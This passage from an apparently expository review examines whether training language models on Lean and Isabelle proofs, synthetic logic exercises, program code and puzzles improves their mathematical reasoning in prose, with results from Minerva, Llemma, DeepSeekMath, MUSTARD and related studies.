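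The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%, so Minerva's result was the first strong evidence that prose alone can teach a model to solve mathematical problems. The added text came from web pages and papers, and the model was trained only to predict the next token. Minerva had no calculator, and no proof assistant was used at any stage. PaLM's original training data included program code, possibly with a few Lean or Isabelle files, but PaLM could solve very few of the problems without the added text.

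Memorised answers don't seem to explain the scores. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the largest majorities among its sampled answers. They searched the web part of the training text for close matches and found none of the problems. They also altered twenty problems, rewording some and changing the numbers in others, and saw no clear drop in accuracy.

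Lewkowycz and colleagues never trained a version of Minerva with formal text added, so their results can't show whether it would have helped. The results also don't refute the necessity claim, because the scores depend only on final answers.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lewkowycz and colleagues read solutions by the 62-billion-parameter model and counted those that reached the right answer by incomplete or incorrect reasoning. Averaged over MATH, these made up about 8% of the solutions with a right answer. The share was below 5% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 30% at the hardest. These figures are rough because they come from at most twenty solutions per level, but the increase is worrying for anyone who hopes to extend the same method from school problems to research.

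At least one of the 256 solutions had the right answer for 84.5% of the problems, but majority voting chose the right answer for only 43.4%. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected cases in which a single solution had the right answer and estimated that 30% of them involved faulty reasoning. Allowing for this, they still put the share of problems with a sound solution above 68%. So for roughly a quarter of the problems, the model had probably written a sound solution that voting missed and a reliable checker might have found.

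One of Minerva's sample outputs shows how small a flaw in a prose proof can be. The task, from a Polish school exam, is to prove that (a² + b²)/2 > ((a + b)/2)² whenever a and b are different. The largest Minerva model correctly reduces this to (a − b)² > 0, "which is true, because the square of a real number is positive". But the square of 0 is not positive, so the last step is valid only because a and b are different, which the solution never mentions. Many teachers would accept the proof anyway, but Lean would not accept it until someone supplied the fact that a − b is not zero.

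Training on formal proofs is supposed to fix gaps like this one, but the Minerva experiments do not show whether it does.

### Llemma and Proof-Pile-2

Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) deliberately included formal proofs in the training data for *Llemma*, and they published the data. They started from Code Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on an additional 500 billion tokens of program code, and trained it further on Proof-Pile-2, a collection of 55 billion tokens. The collection contains 29 billion tokens of arXiv papers, 15 billion from the web collection OpenWebMath, and 11 billion of mathematical code in 17 languages, which they named AlgebraicStack.

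Most of this code is ordinary programming, with Python alone making up 56%. Isabelle contributes 1.09 billion tokens, Lean 286 million and Rocq (then called Coq) 282 million. Together, these formal languages make up 15% of AlgebraicStack and 3% of Proof-Pile-2. Their share of Llemma's training mix was smaller, about 2% by this count, because the mix contained four times as much web text as code and twice as much text from papers as code.

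The Lean portion is nevertheless several times the size of Mathlib, probably because it draws on many other projects and contains proof states. Azerbayev and colleagues used a tool to extract each state from Mathlib together with the tactic that follows it. They also included proof states for 251,000 Isabelle theorems.

Llemma improved on Code Llama in both prose and formal mathematics. On MATH, the version with 7 billion weights scored 18.0%, up from Code Llama's 4.5%, and the version with 34 billion scored 25.0%, up from 12.2%. Azerbayev and colleagues tested formal mathematics with two tasks on the test half of miniF2F. In the first, the model suggests a tactic, Lean runs it and returns the new proof state, and the search continues from there. The smaller model's success rate rose from 20.5% to 26.2%. In the second, the model translates a prose proof into an Isabelle proof, and Isabelle's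 automation fills in small steps. The smaller model's rate rose from 17.6% to 22.1%, but the automation alone proved 20.5% of the theorems. The larger Llemma did slightly worse than the smaller one on both tasks, perhaps because it had a quarter as much of the extra training.

The smaller Llemma scored four points higher on MATH than the Minerva of similar size, which scored 14.1%. The formal text in Llemma's training data could explain the gap, but so could its different starting model, its training on far more code or its different web pages.

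Azerbayev and colleagues did test the mixture, by training Code Llama briefly on six proportions of papers, web pages and code and measuring the *perplexity* of each version on the MATH training problems. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A value of 1.5 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had 1.5 equally likely options at each point, so lower is better.

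Of the six mixtures, the one with two parts papers, four parts web pages and one part code had the lowest perplexity, 1.478, and the worst had 1.489. The differences are tiny, and doubling the code didn't have a consistent effect: it raised perplexity to 1.482 in the best mixture but lowered it from 1.487 to 1.485 in the mixture with equal parts papers and web pages.

More code in these runs meant more Lean and Isabelle but also more Python, of which there was almost four times as much as formal text. No run removed only the formal text, so the experiments don't show what it contributed to Llemma's performance in prose or in Lean.

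### DeepSeekMath and the choice of prose

The Chinese company DeepSeek put most of its effort into finding better web pages. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) built their collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, as follows.

1. They removed duplicates, which left about 40 billion pages.
2. They trained a small, fast classifier to recognise mathematical pages. Its positive examples were 500,000 pages from OpenWebMath and its negative examples 500,000 random web pages.
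3. They ranked the archive by the classifier's scores and kept the top pages, amounting to 40 billion tokens in the first round.
4. They looked for sites where this had caught more than 10% of the pages, such as the forum MathOverflow. People then marked the parts of each site that contained mathematics, and the pages there that the classifier had missed became new positive examples.
5. They retrained the classifier on the larger set and repeated the process. They stopped after the fourth round, because the third had already found nearly 98% of its data.

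The result was 35.5 million pages with 120 billion tokens. Shao and colleagues removed any of these pages that overlapped with common benchmarks. The classifier estimates how much a page resembles other mathematical pages, and no step in the procedure tests whether the mathematics is correct. This approach is almost the opposite of Szegedy's plan to train on what a checker has accepted.

To compare collections, Shao and colleagues gave copies of the same model, with 1.3 billion weights, 150 billion tokens of further training each. GSM8K in the table is a set of school word problems. (Token counts vary a little between developers, who split text in different ways.)

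| Text for the further training | Size in tokens | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile (mostly arXiv papers) | 8.9 billion | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OpenWebMath (web pages) | 13.6 billion | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 (papers, web pages, code) | 51.9 billion | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus (web pages) | 120.2 billion | 23.8% | 13.6% |

The DeepSeekMath Corpus, the new web collection, did best. Size was part of the reason, since training on 150 billion tokens means repeating a small collection many times. But the DeepSeekMath Corpus was already ahead at 50 billion tokens, when the Proof-Pile-2 model had trained on its collection about once.

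The third and fourth rows are almost an unintended test of formal text. Proof-Pile-2 combines OpenWebMath with papers and AlgebraicStack, and training on it gave a MATH score 2.3 points higher than training on OpenWebMath alone. Papers alone barely helped, so the gain might come from the code, which includes Lean and Isabelle. But repetition explains the gain at least as well. The OpenWebMath model was trained on the same pages about eleven times, while the Proof-Pile-2 model was trained on them about six times and spent the rest of its training on fresh material. Formal text was again only about 2% of the mix.

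The failure of the papers surprised Shao and colleagues, who tried a second, larger collection of arXiv papers and a second model with 7 billion weights. This model had already trained on code and scored 12.5% on MATH. After training on either collection, it scored between 11% and 12%. Its success rate at turning prose proofs into Isabelle fell from 21.7% to 16.4% with one collection and 11.9% with the other. Shao and colleagues warn that they did not test papers combined with other text or on larger models, where benefits might appear.

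One plausible reason is that research papers skip routine steps, which are most of what school benchmarks test. A model trained only on papers may also get worse at answering questions. The choice of prose can matter a great deal. Lean would look much better in a comparison with arXiv papers than in one with good web pages, and only the comparison with web pages would fairly test the claim that formal text is useful.

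The experiments on program code are better designed for this purpose because they include a proper control. Shao and colleagues trained one copy of the small model on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. A second copy had the same training, but with general text in place of the code. The general text alone barely changed the MATH score (3.0% before, 3.2% after), which suggests that Minerva's gains, too, came from the mathematics and not just from longer training. After the mathematical stage, the copy that had started with code scored 15.3% on MATH, compared with 14.4% for the other, and 21.9% on GSM8K, compared with 19.1%.

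Shao and colleagues conclude that code training improves mathematical reasoning. Their evidence is fairly weak when the model works without tools. The difference on MATH is about 45 problems out of 5,000, not much more than chance could produce, and they report only one run of each kind. When they mixed code and mathematics in a single stage, the model scored 12.1% on MATH, lower than the 13.1% from mathematics alone. They suggest that such a small model may lack the capacity to learn from both at once.

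Their main model, with 7 billion weights, started from a code model and was trained on another 500 billion tokens. The new web collection supplied 56% of these, general code 20%, and arXiv papers 10%, even though the papers had performed poorly in the experiments. AlgebraicStack supplied 4%, so formal text made up about 0.6% of the total. The model scored 36.2% on MATH, ahead of a Minerva model 77 times its size. Its score later rose to 51.7% after fine-tuning on solutions written in prose, program code or a mix of the two, followed by reinforcement learning on prose solutions. Shao and colleagues varied the web pages, the papers and the code, but never the formal text by itself.

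### Formal text in recent collections

Developers have since built larger collections in much the same way. MegaMath, from 2025, also uses a classifier to find mathematical web pages. Its code comes from eleven programming languages, which Zhou and colleagues chose for their use in scientific computing or their large share of existing code. None of them is Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. The web pages may still contain some Lean, but Zhou and colleagues did not try to collect it. *Nemotron-CC-Math* concentrates on Minerva's problem of preserving formulas. Its developers opened each page in a text-only browser and had a language model standardise the notation. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a general model that was trained on four passes through this collection in its main training stage.

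Training data now regularly includes machine-written mathematics as well. It accounts for at least 19 billion of the 100 billion tokens in the late training stage that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. The pretraining data for Nvidia's model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) includes machine-written exercises in formal logic.

Some developers include proof-assistant code in their pretraining data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an openly documented general model, includes AlgebraicStack, which contains such code. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq code made up about 0.04% of the roughly 4 trillion tokens if the developers used all of AlgebraicStack.

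Lean has a larger role in fine-tuning. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's researchers collected 580,000 theorems from mathematical forums and had a language model translate them into 550,000 Lean statements. They checked the translations by translating them back into prose, one of the filters that Szegedy had suggested. The final set has 300,000 statements, each with a correct proof and the reasoning that led to it. This is a lot of formal material, but it was only one of many parts of the training, so its effect on the model's reasoning in prose can't be determined from the final scores.

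### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published pretraining study from 2025 or 2026 that adds or removes Lean or Isabelle text, holds everything else fixed and tests the model on prose problems. The closest is *NanoProof* (2026), which describes a small open Lean prover. Its developers trained it on mathematical web pages and then, as an optional stage, on 64 million tokens of Lean code. They tested it on miniF2F, a formal benchmark, so any effect on prose problems is unknown.

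An older experiment, *LIME* (2021), did isolate formal text. It pretrained one small model on proof steps from Metamath, another formal language, and a second on translations between English and German, then fine-tuned both on a reasoning task in Isabelle. Pretraining on Metamath helped, while pretraining on translations hurt slightly. But the Isabelle task is itself formal, and nobody would expect German translations to teach mathematics. Pretraining on the Isabelle task also did not help with Metamath. If practice in one formal language does not reliably carry over to another, there is less reason to assume that it carries over to prose.

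The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. *MathCoder2* (2024) trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on mathematical text with and without short programs that carry out the calculations, and the programs raised its scores on all five prose benchmarks. Researchers could repeat the comparison with Lean proofs in place of the programs. Proof-Pile-2 has enough formal text to fill 5% of a 150-billion-token run if the model trains on it four or five times.

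Deciding what to measure is harder. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, 400 billion tokens of code changed the MATH score by about one point, so a few billion tokens of Lean might have an effect too small to detect. Final answers are also the wrong thing to measure. If Lean teaches a model anything about writing prose, it is presumably to state its assumptions and leave no gaps, but a solution like Minerva's proof of the inequality can omit assumptions and steps and still get full marks. A better test would count by hand, as Lewkowycz and colleagues did, how many of a model's right answers came from faulty reasoning, and check whether training on Lean lowers that number.

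## Training on synthetic logic and on program code

Besides Lean, researchers have trained models on other text that follows exact rules, such as machine-made logic exercises, meaningless strings of symbols, program code and puzzles. These experiments often had better controls than the Lean experiments, and researchers tested many of the models in ordinary language. If exactness itself teaches reasoning, training on these texts should improve reasoning too.

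### Logic exercises written by a program

In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 training examples with a program that invents deductions and puts them into English. They argue that human writing is a poor source of reasoning examples because it is full of fallacies, for example in online debates.

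The program starts with a random inference rule, for example the rule that F follows from "F and G". It then looks for a second rule that can use F as a premise, such as modus ponens, which derives H from F and "if F then H". It goes on like this for up to eight steps. Next it adds up to 20 distractors, which are facts that look useful but lack something the deduction would need. Finally it replaces the letters with random statements, using a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, and picks one of many English phrasings for each formula. Here is a small example made to the same recipe:

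| Part | Formula | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact 1 | F ∧ G | The raft is salty and the raft sings. |
| Fact 2 | F → H | If the raft is salty, the comet is a lawyer. |
| Fact 3 (distractor) | (F ∧ K) → J | A salty raft and a wooden drum lead to the moss voting. |
| Hypothesis | H | The comet is a lawyer. |
| Step 1, from fact 1 | F | The raft is salty. |
| Step 2, from step 1 and fact 2 | H | The comet is a lawyer. |
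| Label | | proved |

The model receives the facts and the hypothesis and learns to write the steps and the label. If the hypothesis were "The moss votes", the right label would be "unknown", because no fact mentions a wooden drum. The content is deliberately absurd so that the model can't answer from memory, as it could if asked whether the Earth has gravity. The steps it learns from are valid by construction, so they don't need to be checked with a proof assistant.

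Morishita and colleagues trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on one pass through the examples. That is about 0.1 billion tokens, next to more than 15 trillion in the original pretraining. For comparison, they gave other copies the same training on three older logic corpora. These are the larger model's average scores, in per cent:

| Logic corpus | Inference rules | Logic | Mathematics | Code |
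| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 2 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| RuleTaker | 2 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 |
| FLD | 13 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 52.0 |
| FLD×2 (the new corpus) | about 50 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 |

A three-point gain in mathematics is large for so little training on text that contains no mathematics. The PARARULE-Plus row suggests that extra training on just any logic exercises would not produce it. But RuleTaker, which has the same number of rules as PARARULE-Plus and an equally small vocabulary, added two points, and it isn't clear why the two differ.

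To find out which features mattered, Morishita and colleagues trained the smaller model on five reduced versions of their corpus. Leaving out the distractors lowered its logic score by 2.3 points. In mathematics, the full corpus had raised the model's score from 39.6% to 43.2%, and with each of the reduced versions it scored between 42.8% and 43.1%. One of these versions contained only single-step deductions, and another contained only two rules. The improvement in mathematics therefore probably did not come from practice at long chains of steps or from knowledge of many rules.

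Some of the gain may have come from practice at setting out an answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the larger model's score with step-by-step reasoning rose from 50.1% to 60.8% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but only from 82.1% to 83.6% when the model had three examples whose format it could copy. The smaller model doesn't show this pattern, so I would not rely heavily on it.

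The training can also do harm. Morishita and colleagues expected the invented facts in the training data to displace real ones, so they used a training method that keeps the weights close to their original values. When they trained the smaller model on PARARULE-Plus without this method, its mathematics score fell from 39.6% to 29.1%.

The main gap in the experiment is that it did not train a copy of the model on the same amount of good mathematical prose (0.1 billion tokens). The results show that exact text can be better than no further training, but the usefulness claim requires a comparison with such prose.

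### Symbols without meaning

*LIME*, which Szegedy and Yuhuai Wu both worked on, had earlier used exercises without meaning. Each exercise has three parts. The rule is a random string such as A\*A+B=C, the case is a list of substitutions (a for A, b for B, d+e for C), and the result is the string after substitution, a\*a+b=d+e. The model sees two of the parts and predicts the third. Predicting the result represents deduction, predicting the case represents abduction (guessing what would explain an observation), and predicting the rule represents induction. The strings don't have to be true or even make sense as equations.

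Two hours of this training on a single graphics processor made small models much better at formal tasks. Accuracy at filling in a missing step of an Isabelle proof rose from 20.4% to 26.9%, and accuracy at naming the next lemma in a Lean proof rose from 15.8% to 29.8%. Pretraining on real Metamath proofs, with 40 times as much computation, raised the Isabelle score only to 23.1%.

That last comparison counts against the idea that models benefit from formal proofs because the proofs are valid, since random strings have no validity to teach. The models more likely learned to copy and substitute symbols accurately, a skill they lacked because they started from random weights. A large language model has presumably already learned this from ordinary text. The tests also covered only formal tasks.

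More recent studies do test models on prose. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) describes models trained on strings of correctly matched brackets before English. These models then predicted English better than models whose first stage was additional English. Training first on random strings worsened the results, as did training on too many brackets.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on simple generated exercises, such as sorting a list or removing its duplicates. After 2.1 million tokens of exercises, a model needed 55% of the usual amount of web text to reach the same loss (the quantity that pretraining minimises). The figure was 67% for program code and, after 10.4 million tokens of exercises, 86% for mathematics questions in ordinary language. In separate tests on small algorithmic tasks, shuffling the exercises removed the benefit,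 so the benefit depends on their structure.

Jiang and colleagues tested only models of up to 1.3 billion weights, and a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better arguments. The effect may also be fragile. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) trained models on bracket strings before several human languages and found that the strings do not always help. If the effect does hold up, a developer could get it from a few million tokens of sorted lists, which cost nothing to make, so it would be a poor reason to translate mathematics into Lean.

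### Program code

Lean is itself a programming language, and program code resembles it more closely than bracket sequences do. Code has an exact grammar, each line depends on earlier definitions, and a machine can run it. There is also enough code for large experiments.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion weights. In one series, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all. They then tested these models on 11 tasks that involve reasoning in ordinary language, such as answering questions and completing sentences. The model trained on 25% code scored highest, beating the one trained without code by 3.4% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50 to about 51.7. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one trained without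 it.

The order of training mattered too. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then 200 billion of mostly text did 8.8% better than one trained on 400 billion tokens of text. This is close to the comparison needed to test the usefulness claim, because both models were trained on the same number of tokens and tested in prose, although the test was not mathematical.

Aryabumi and colleagues also tested a private collection of machine-written Python problems that had passed formal verification. When they replaced 10% of the code in a code-only run with this collection, the reasoning score rose by 9%. Verification may have caused the gain, but the collection was also cleaner and more uniform than code from the web. Separating these explanations would require a run on similar but unverified problems, which is missing.

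In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They built a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated plain programs, stripped of comments and explanations, from pages that mix code with prose. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another without the plain programs, which they replaced with more of the other data. The model trained on the plain programs scored 14.4% lower on mathematics, again in relative terms, and 22.6% lower on the MATH benchmark.

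Their detailed results for four other models are less dramatic. All four scored higher without the programs on a 500-problem selection from MATH (33.6% against 26.4% for one model), but higher with them on the harder OlympiadBench. For three of the four, the average over all the mathematics tests differed by only one to two points. Plain code seems to do little for mathematics and may do some harm by taking the place of other text.

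The disagreement with Aryabumi and colleagues may come from how the two groups treated pages that mix code and text. In many of their runs, Aryabumi and colleagues counted web-page source and similar files as code, although these contain a great deal of ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues kept all mixed pages in the training data for both of their models. If the benefit comes from the mixed pages, the two results are compatible. The two groups also tested different skills. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that code helped with arithmetic and with tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but could hurt on purely linguistic and factual tasks. The gain of about one point on MATH in the DeepSeekMath experiments is broadly consistent with this finding.

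Zhao and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell code from ordinary text and used it to find which of their mathematical documents were laid out like code. It picked long solutions with indented lines, explicit subgoals and separate cases. When these replaced part of the other mathematics, with the total unchanged, the MATH score rose by 23%, while the score on the easy word problems of GSM8K fell by 6%. The chosen documents were probably better in other ways as well. Still, explicit structure in mathematics written for people had a larger effect here than anyone has shown for plain code.

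### Reinforcement learning on puzzles

Logic puzzles suit reinforcement learning because a program can generate them and check the answers. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every islander either always tells the truth or always lies. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a liar" and Bob says "We both tell the truth". If Bob were truthful, Ann would be too, but then her statement would make Bob a liar, which is a contradiction. So Bob lies and Ann tells the truth. The model reasons in prose, but only its final answer determines the reward.

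*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative comparison because it trains the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, separately on puzzles and on mathematics. The model scored 56.4% on the 500-problem selection from MATH before this training, 68.4% after training on 5,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles, and 76.0% after training on 10,000 ordinary mathematics problems. The higher score from mathematics training is unsurprising, since that training used more problems and they were of the same kind as those in the test. Still, for a developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics, the ordinary mathematics problems were the better choice here.

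Even the 12-point gain from puzzles may overstate what the model learned about reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B had not been trained to follow instructions, and the version that had been started at 69.0%, slightly above the puzzle-trained model. Li and colleagues also found that scores fell badly when the prompt's layout differed between training and testing. After reinforcement learning on programming problems, the same model dropped to 50.8%, partly because it no longer gave its answers in a form that the marking program could read. A model can likewise gain points by learning to give its answers in the right form.

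In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took a model that could already follow instructions and trained it further without any mathematics. They used grid puzzles such as Bridges, in which the player connects islands under fixed constraints. The model first learned to imitate correct solutions by a DeepSeek model, then went through reinforcement learning. They tested it on 100 olympiad-level problems from OlymMATH-Hard and on AIME 2025.

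| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% | 9.4% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% | 27.0% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 29.6% |
| After reinforcement learning with a bonus for unusual correct solutions | 3.2% | 36% | 28.5% |

The rise from 16% to 36% is the best evidence so far that practice on rule-governed problems can carry over to hard mathematics. But most of the AIME gain came from the imitation stage, where the model imitated solutions from a much stronger reasoner and could have learned that reasoner's habits as well as the logic. The model still solved only about 3% of OlymMATH-Hard problems on a single try.

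Maniparambil and colleagues also tracked how the solutions changed, using a classifier to label each passage as calculating, checking, backtracking and so on. Solutions to OlymMATH-Hard problems had about three passages before the puzzle training and about twenty after the imitation stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lengthened the longest unbroken run of setting up, calculating and checking from 3.2 passages to 6.6 on average. It also made the model give up on failing approaches less often, but the bonus for unusual solutions partly reversed this. Practice at long chains of steps therefore probably explains much of the gain here, unlike in the logic corpus.

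A shortage of tasks is unlikely to limit this kind of training. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents expand 400 families of logic tasks to 953, and had other agents solve them independently to filter out badly posed ones. Training on the expanded set led to a score on AIME 2025 three points higher than training on the original set.

### From salty rafts to Lean

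Nothing in the logic corpus depends on English. The deduction about the raft is a single line in Lean:

```lean
example (F G H : Prop) (h1 : F ∧ G) (h2 : F → H) : H := h2 h1.left
```

Here `h1.left` extracts F from the first fact, and `h2` turns it into H. The same generator could therefore write each deduction in both English and Lean, and researchers could train one copy of a model on each version and test both in English. That would separate the effect of the notation from the effect of the logic, which none of the experiments above does. I expect the copy trained on English to do better, because the test is in English and the English version includes the intermediate conclusion that the raft is salty, which is only implicit in the Lean line.

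Mathlib contains mathematical ideas that the generated exercises lack. A random deduction has no definitions worth knowing and no idea like the choice of k + m in the proof about even numbers. Training on Lean might therefore help more than training on these substitutes, but the benefit would then come from mathematical content, which is far more plentiful in prose.

People hope that formal training will teach models to notice missing assumptions. One case from Morishita and colleagues bears on this, and it is the strongest reason, though a narrow one, to expect exact text to help. The larger Llama model was told that Vivian is confused, but the facts it was given didn't settle whether Rhett is. Before the logic training, it concluded that Rhett was confused too. Afterward, it correctly answered that the facts don't settle the question. Nobody has tested whether a model trained this way would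 also catch a gap in its own proof, such as the unstated use of a ≠ b in Minerva's inequality proof.

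## Using proof checkers to train models that reason in prose

Researchers can also test whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in Lean or Isabelle improves a model's reasoning in prose, but studies that report prose scores before and after such training are hard to find. Most researchers interested in prose have instead used a proof checker to choose which prose a model trains on or to mark the mistakes in it.

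### What heavy training on Lean does to a model

The best-documented side effect of training on Lean is a drop in tool use, not a change in prose mathematics. Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a Lean prover based on the general model Qwen3-32B. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Lean alone. On a benchmark that tests whether a model can call outside tools, such as a search function, in the required format, Qwen3-32B scored 89.4%. The prover scored close to zero, even when prompted to use tools.

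Chung and colleagues restored the prover's general tool use by fine-tuning it on 100 examples in which a model searches Mathlib before writing a proof. Its score on the general benchmark rose to 83.8%. The prover can't have learned general tool use from those examples alone, so the Lean training had probably suppressed the ability without erasing it.

Chung and colleagues did not test prose mathematics. Their result suggests that a prover's low score on prose problems would be hard to interpret, because the prover may have lost the ability to solve them or may just be answering everything in Lean.

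*Let's Reason Formally* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that gave mismatched inputs to Kimina-Prover, which thinks in prose before it writes Lean. The prose problem was to prove that 4x³ − 7y³ = 2003 has no integer solutions, while the Lean statement was about a volume. The prover first solved the prose problem correctly, by looking at remainders after division by 7, and then turned to the Lean statement. So it could still reason in prose, although its final output was always Lean.

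Wang and colleagues built a question-answering system around this habit. Suppose the question is to find the smallest number C that satisfies some inequality. A general model, Qwen3-8B, rewrites it as "prove that a smallest such C exists", which avoids putting a guessed answer into the formal statement. Another model translates that into Lean. Kimina-Prover receives the Lean statement together with the original question, and Qwen3-8B then looks for the value of C in the prover's thinking. The scores are pass@16:

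| System | AMC (83 problems) | MATH (500 problems) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| Full system | 84.3% | 89.8% |
| Full system, with Qwen3-8B in place of the Lean prover | 80.7% | 88.3% |

Just under half of the average gain remains without a specialised prover, so that part must come from the extra model calls and the rewritten question. The rest might come from Kimina-Prover's formal training, or from having a second, different model attempt the problem. Each query was also limited to 8,192 tokens. On the problems that only the full system solved, Qwen3-8B alone typically got stuck reflecting on its work and never gave a valid answer, and a higher limit might have let some of those attempts succeed. The system did not use Lean's verdict to choose answers, which Wang and colleagues list among its limitations.

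*Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (Feng and Shi, 2026) uses Lean to choose among a model's answers. The system turns each of eight candidate answers into a Lean statement and picks the model's top choice among those that Lean accepts as well formed. This is a weak test, because a false statement such as "2 + 2 = 5" can be well formed. It may still catch an answer of the wrong kind, such as an interval where the problem asks for a number. The system does not use the results to train the model that solves the problems.

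### Imitation and a model's own attempts

Goedel-Prover-V2's loss may have more to do with its training method than with Lean. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two training methods on the same prose mathematics problems. One copy of Qwen3-14B learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, excluding those with wrong answers. Another copy wrote its own solutions and learned from a reward based on the final answer.

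| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (average of four benchmarks) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Imitation improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, and some of the improvement carried over to science questions. But it made the model much worse at other tasks. On an instruction-following test, one of the four tasks in the last row, the score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% after imitation, compared with 70.0% after reinforcement learning.

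The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 finds that transfer depends on whether training is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from text it wrote itself. Whether the training is reinforcement learning or ordinary fine-tuning matters much less.

The training formula suggests why. Each token adds −log p to the quantity that fine-tuning minimises, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A word given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and a word given 0.01 adds about 4.6. Another model's solutions contain many words that the learner would hardly ever have chosen, often for reasons of style, and training works strongly to raise the probability of each one. A model's own attempts consist mostly of words to which it already gives a high probability, so it can learn to produce the good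 attempts more often while changing little else. The measurements by Huan and colleagues fit this account. Reinforcement learning kept the model's word probabilities closer to the original than imitation did, and the words it affected most included connectives such as "but" and "so". Imitation also shifted the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task.

As in the puzzle experiments, some of the differences probably come from how the model sets out its answers. The starting model scored only 10% on a simple test of questions about a conversation, which a lack of ability doesn't easily explain.

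Huan and colleagues used no formal mathematics, so applying their results to Lean is an inference. Lean proofs written by others are very unlike a general model's usual output, so imitating 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics is the kind of training that should do the most harm. Reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own Lean proofs and the checker scores them should do less harm.

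### Choosing prose with Lean

Trainers can avoid the problem by keeping the training text in prose and using Lean only to select it. In *MUSTARD*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this with a good control. They gave GPT-4 one or two topics from the course list of the educational website Khan Academy and asked it for a problem, a prose solution and a Lean translation of the solution. When Lean rejected the translation, they gave GPT-4 the error message and had it try again.

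Of the 28,316 problems, 5,866 ended up with a solution that passed. Huang and colleagues put together two more sets of the same size, one from the failures and one at random, and fine-tuned copies of Llama 2-7B on each. These are the scores on prose problems, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Fine-tuning set | Problems in the set | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | | 12.8% | 2.6% |
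| failed Lean's check | 5,866 | 14.9% | 3.2% |
| random | 5,866 | 15.4% | 3.6% |
| passed Lean's check | 5,866 | 16.9% | 4.2% |
| everything | 28,316 | 16.0% | 3.8% |

Training on the rejected problems produced about half of the gain on GSM8K, so that part came from practice on problems written by GPT-4, and the rest came from filtering. The effect of filtering is small (on MATH, the passed set beat the random set by three problems out of 500), but the three equal-sized sets ranked in the same order with a smaller model and without worked examples in the prompt. The passed set also beat the full collection, which was almost five times as large.

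It's less clear what the filter selected for. Reviewers who knew both mathematics and Lean judged 88.5% of the prose solutions correct in a sample that had passed and 73.5% in a sample that had failed, so filtering with Lean did remove some incorrect solutions. Harder problems also passed less often. GPT-4's first attempt at a word problem on a single topic passed 38.0% of the time at elementary-school level and 3.6% at university level. The passed set was probably easier on average, and easy problems may be better preparation for GSM8K. A fair comparison would match the sets for difficulty as well as size.

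Some very weak material also passed the filter. In one example that Huang and colleagues show in full, the task is to prove that "the integral of the series" 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … equals ln 2. The problem is garbled, because the series is a number and there is nothing to integrate. The prose proof is just an assertion that the series is known to converge to ln 2. The accompanying Lean statement is instead that the integral of ln(1 + x) from 0 to 1 equals a series much like the one in the problem. Read as ordinary mathematics, this is false, since the integral is about 0.39 and the series as written sums to about −0.69. Huang and colleagues report that the example passed Lean's check, so either there is a misprint or something went wrong with the check. In both cases, a model would learn from this example that citing the result counts as proving it.

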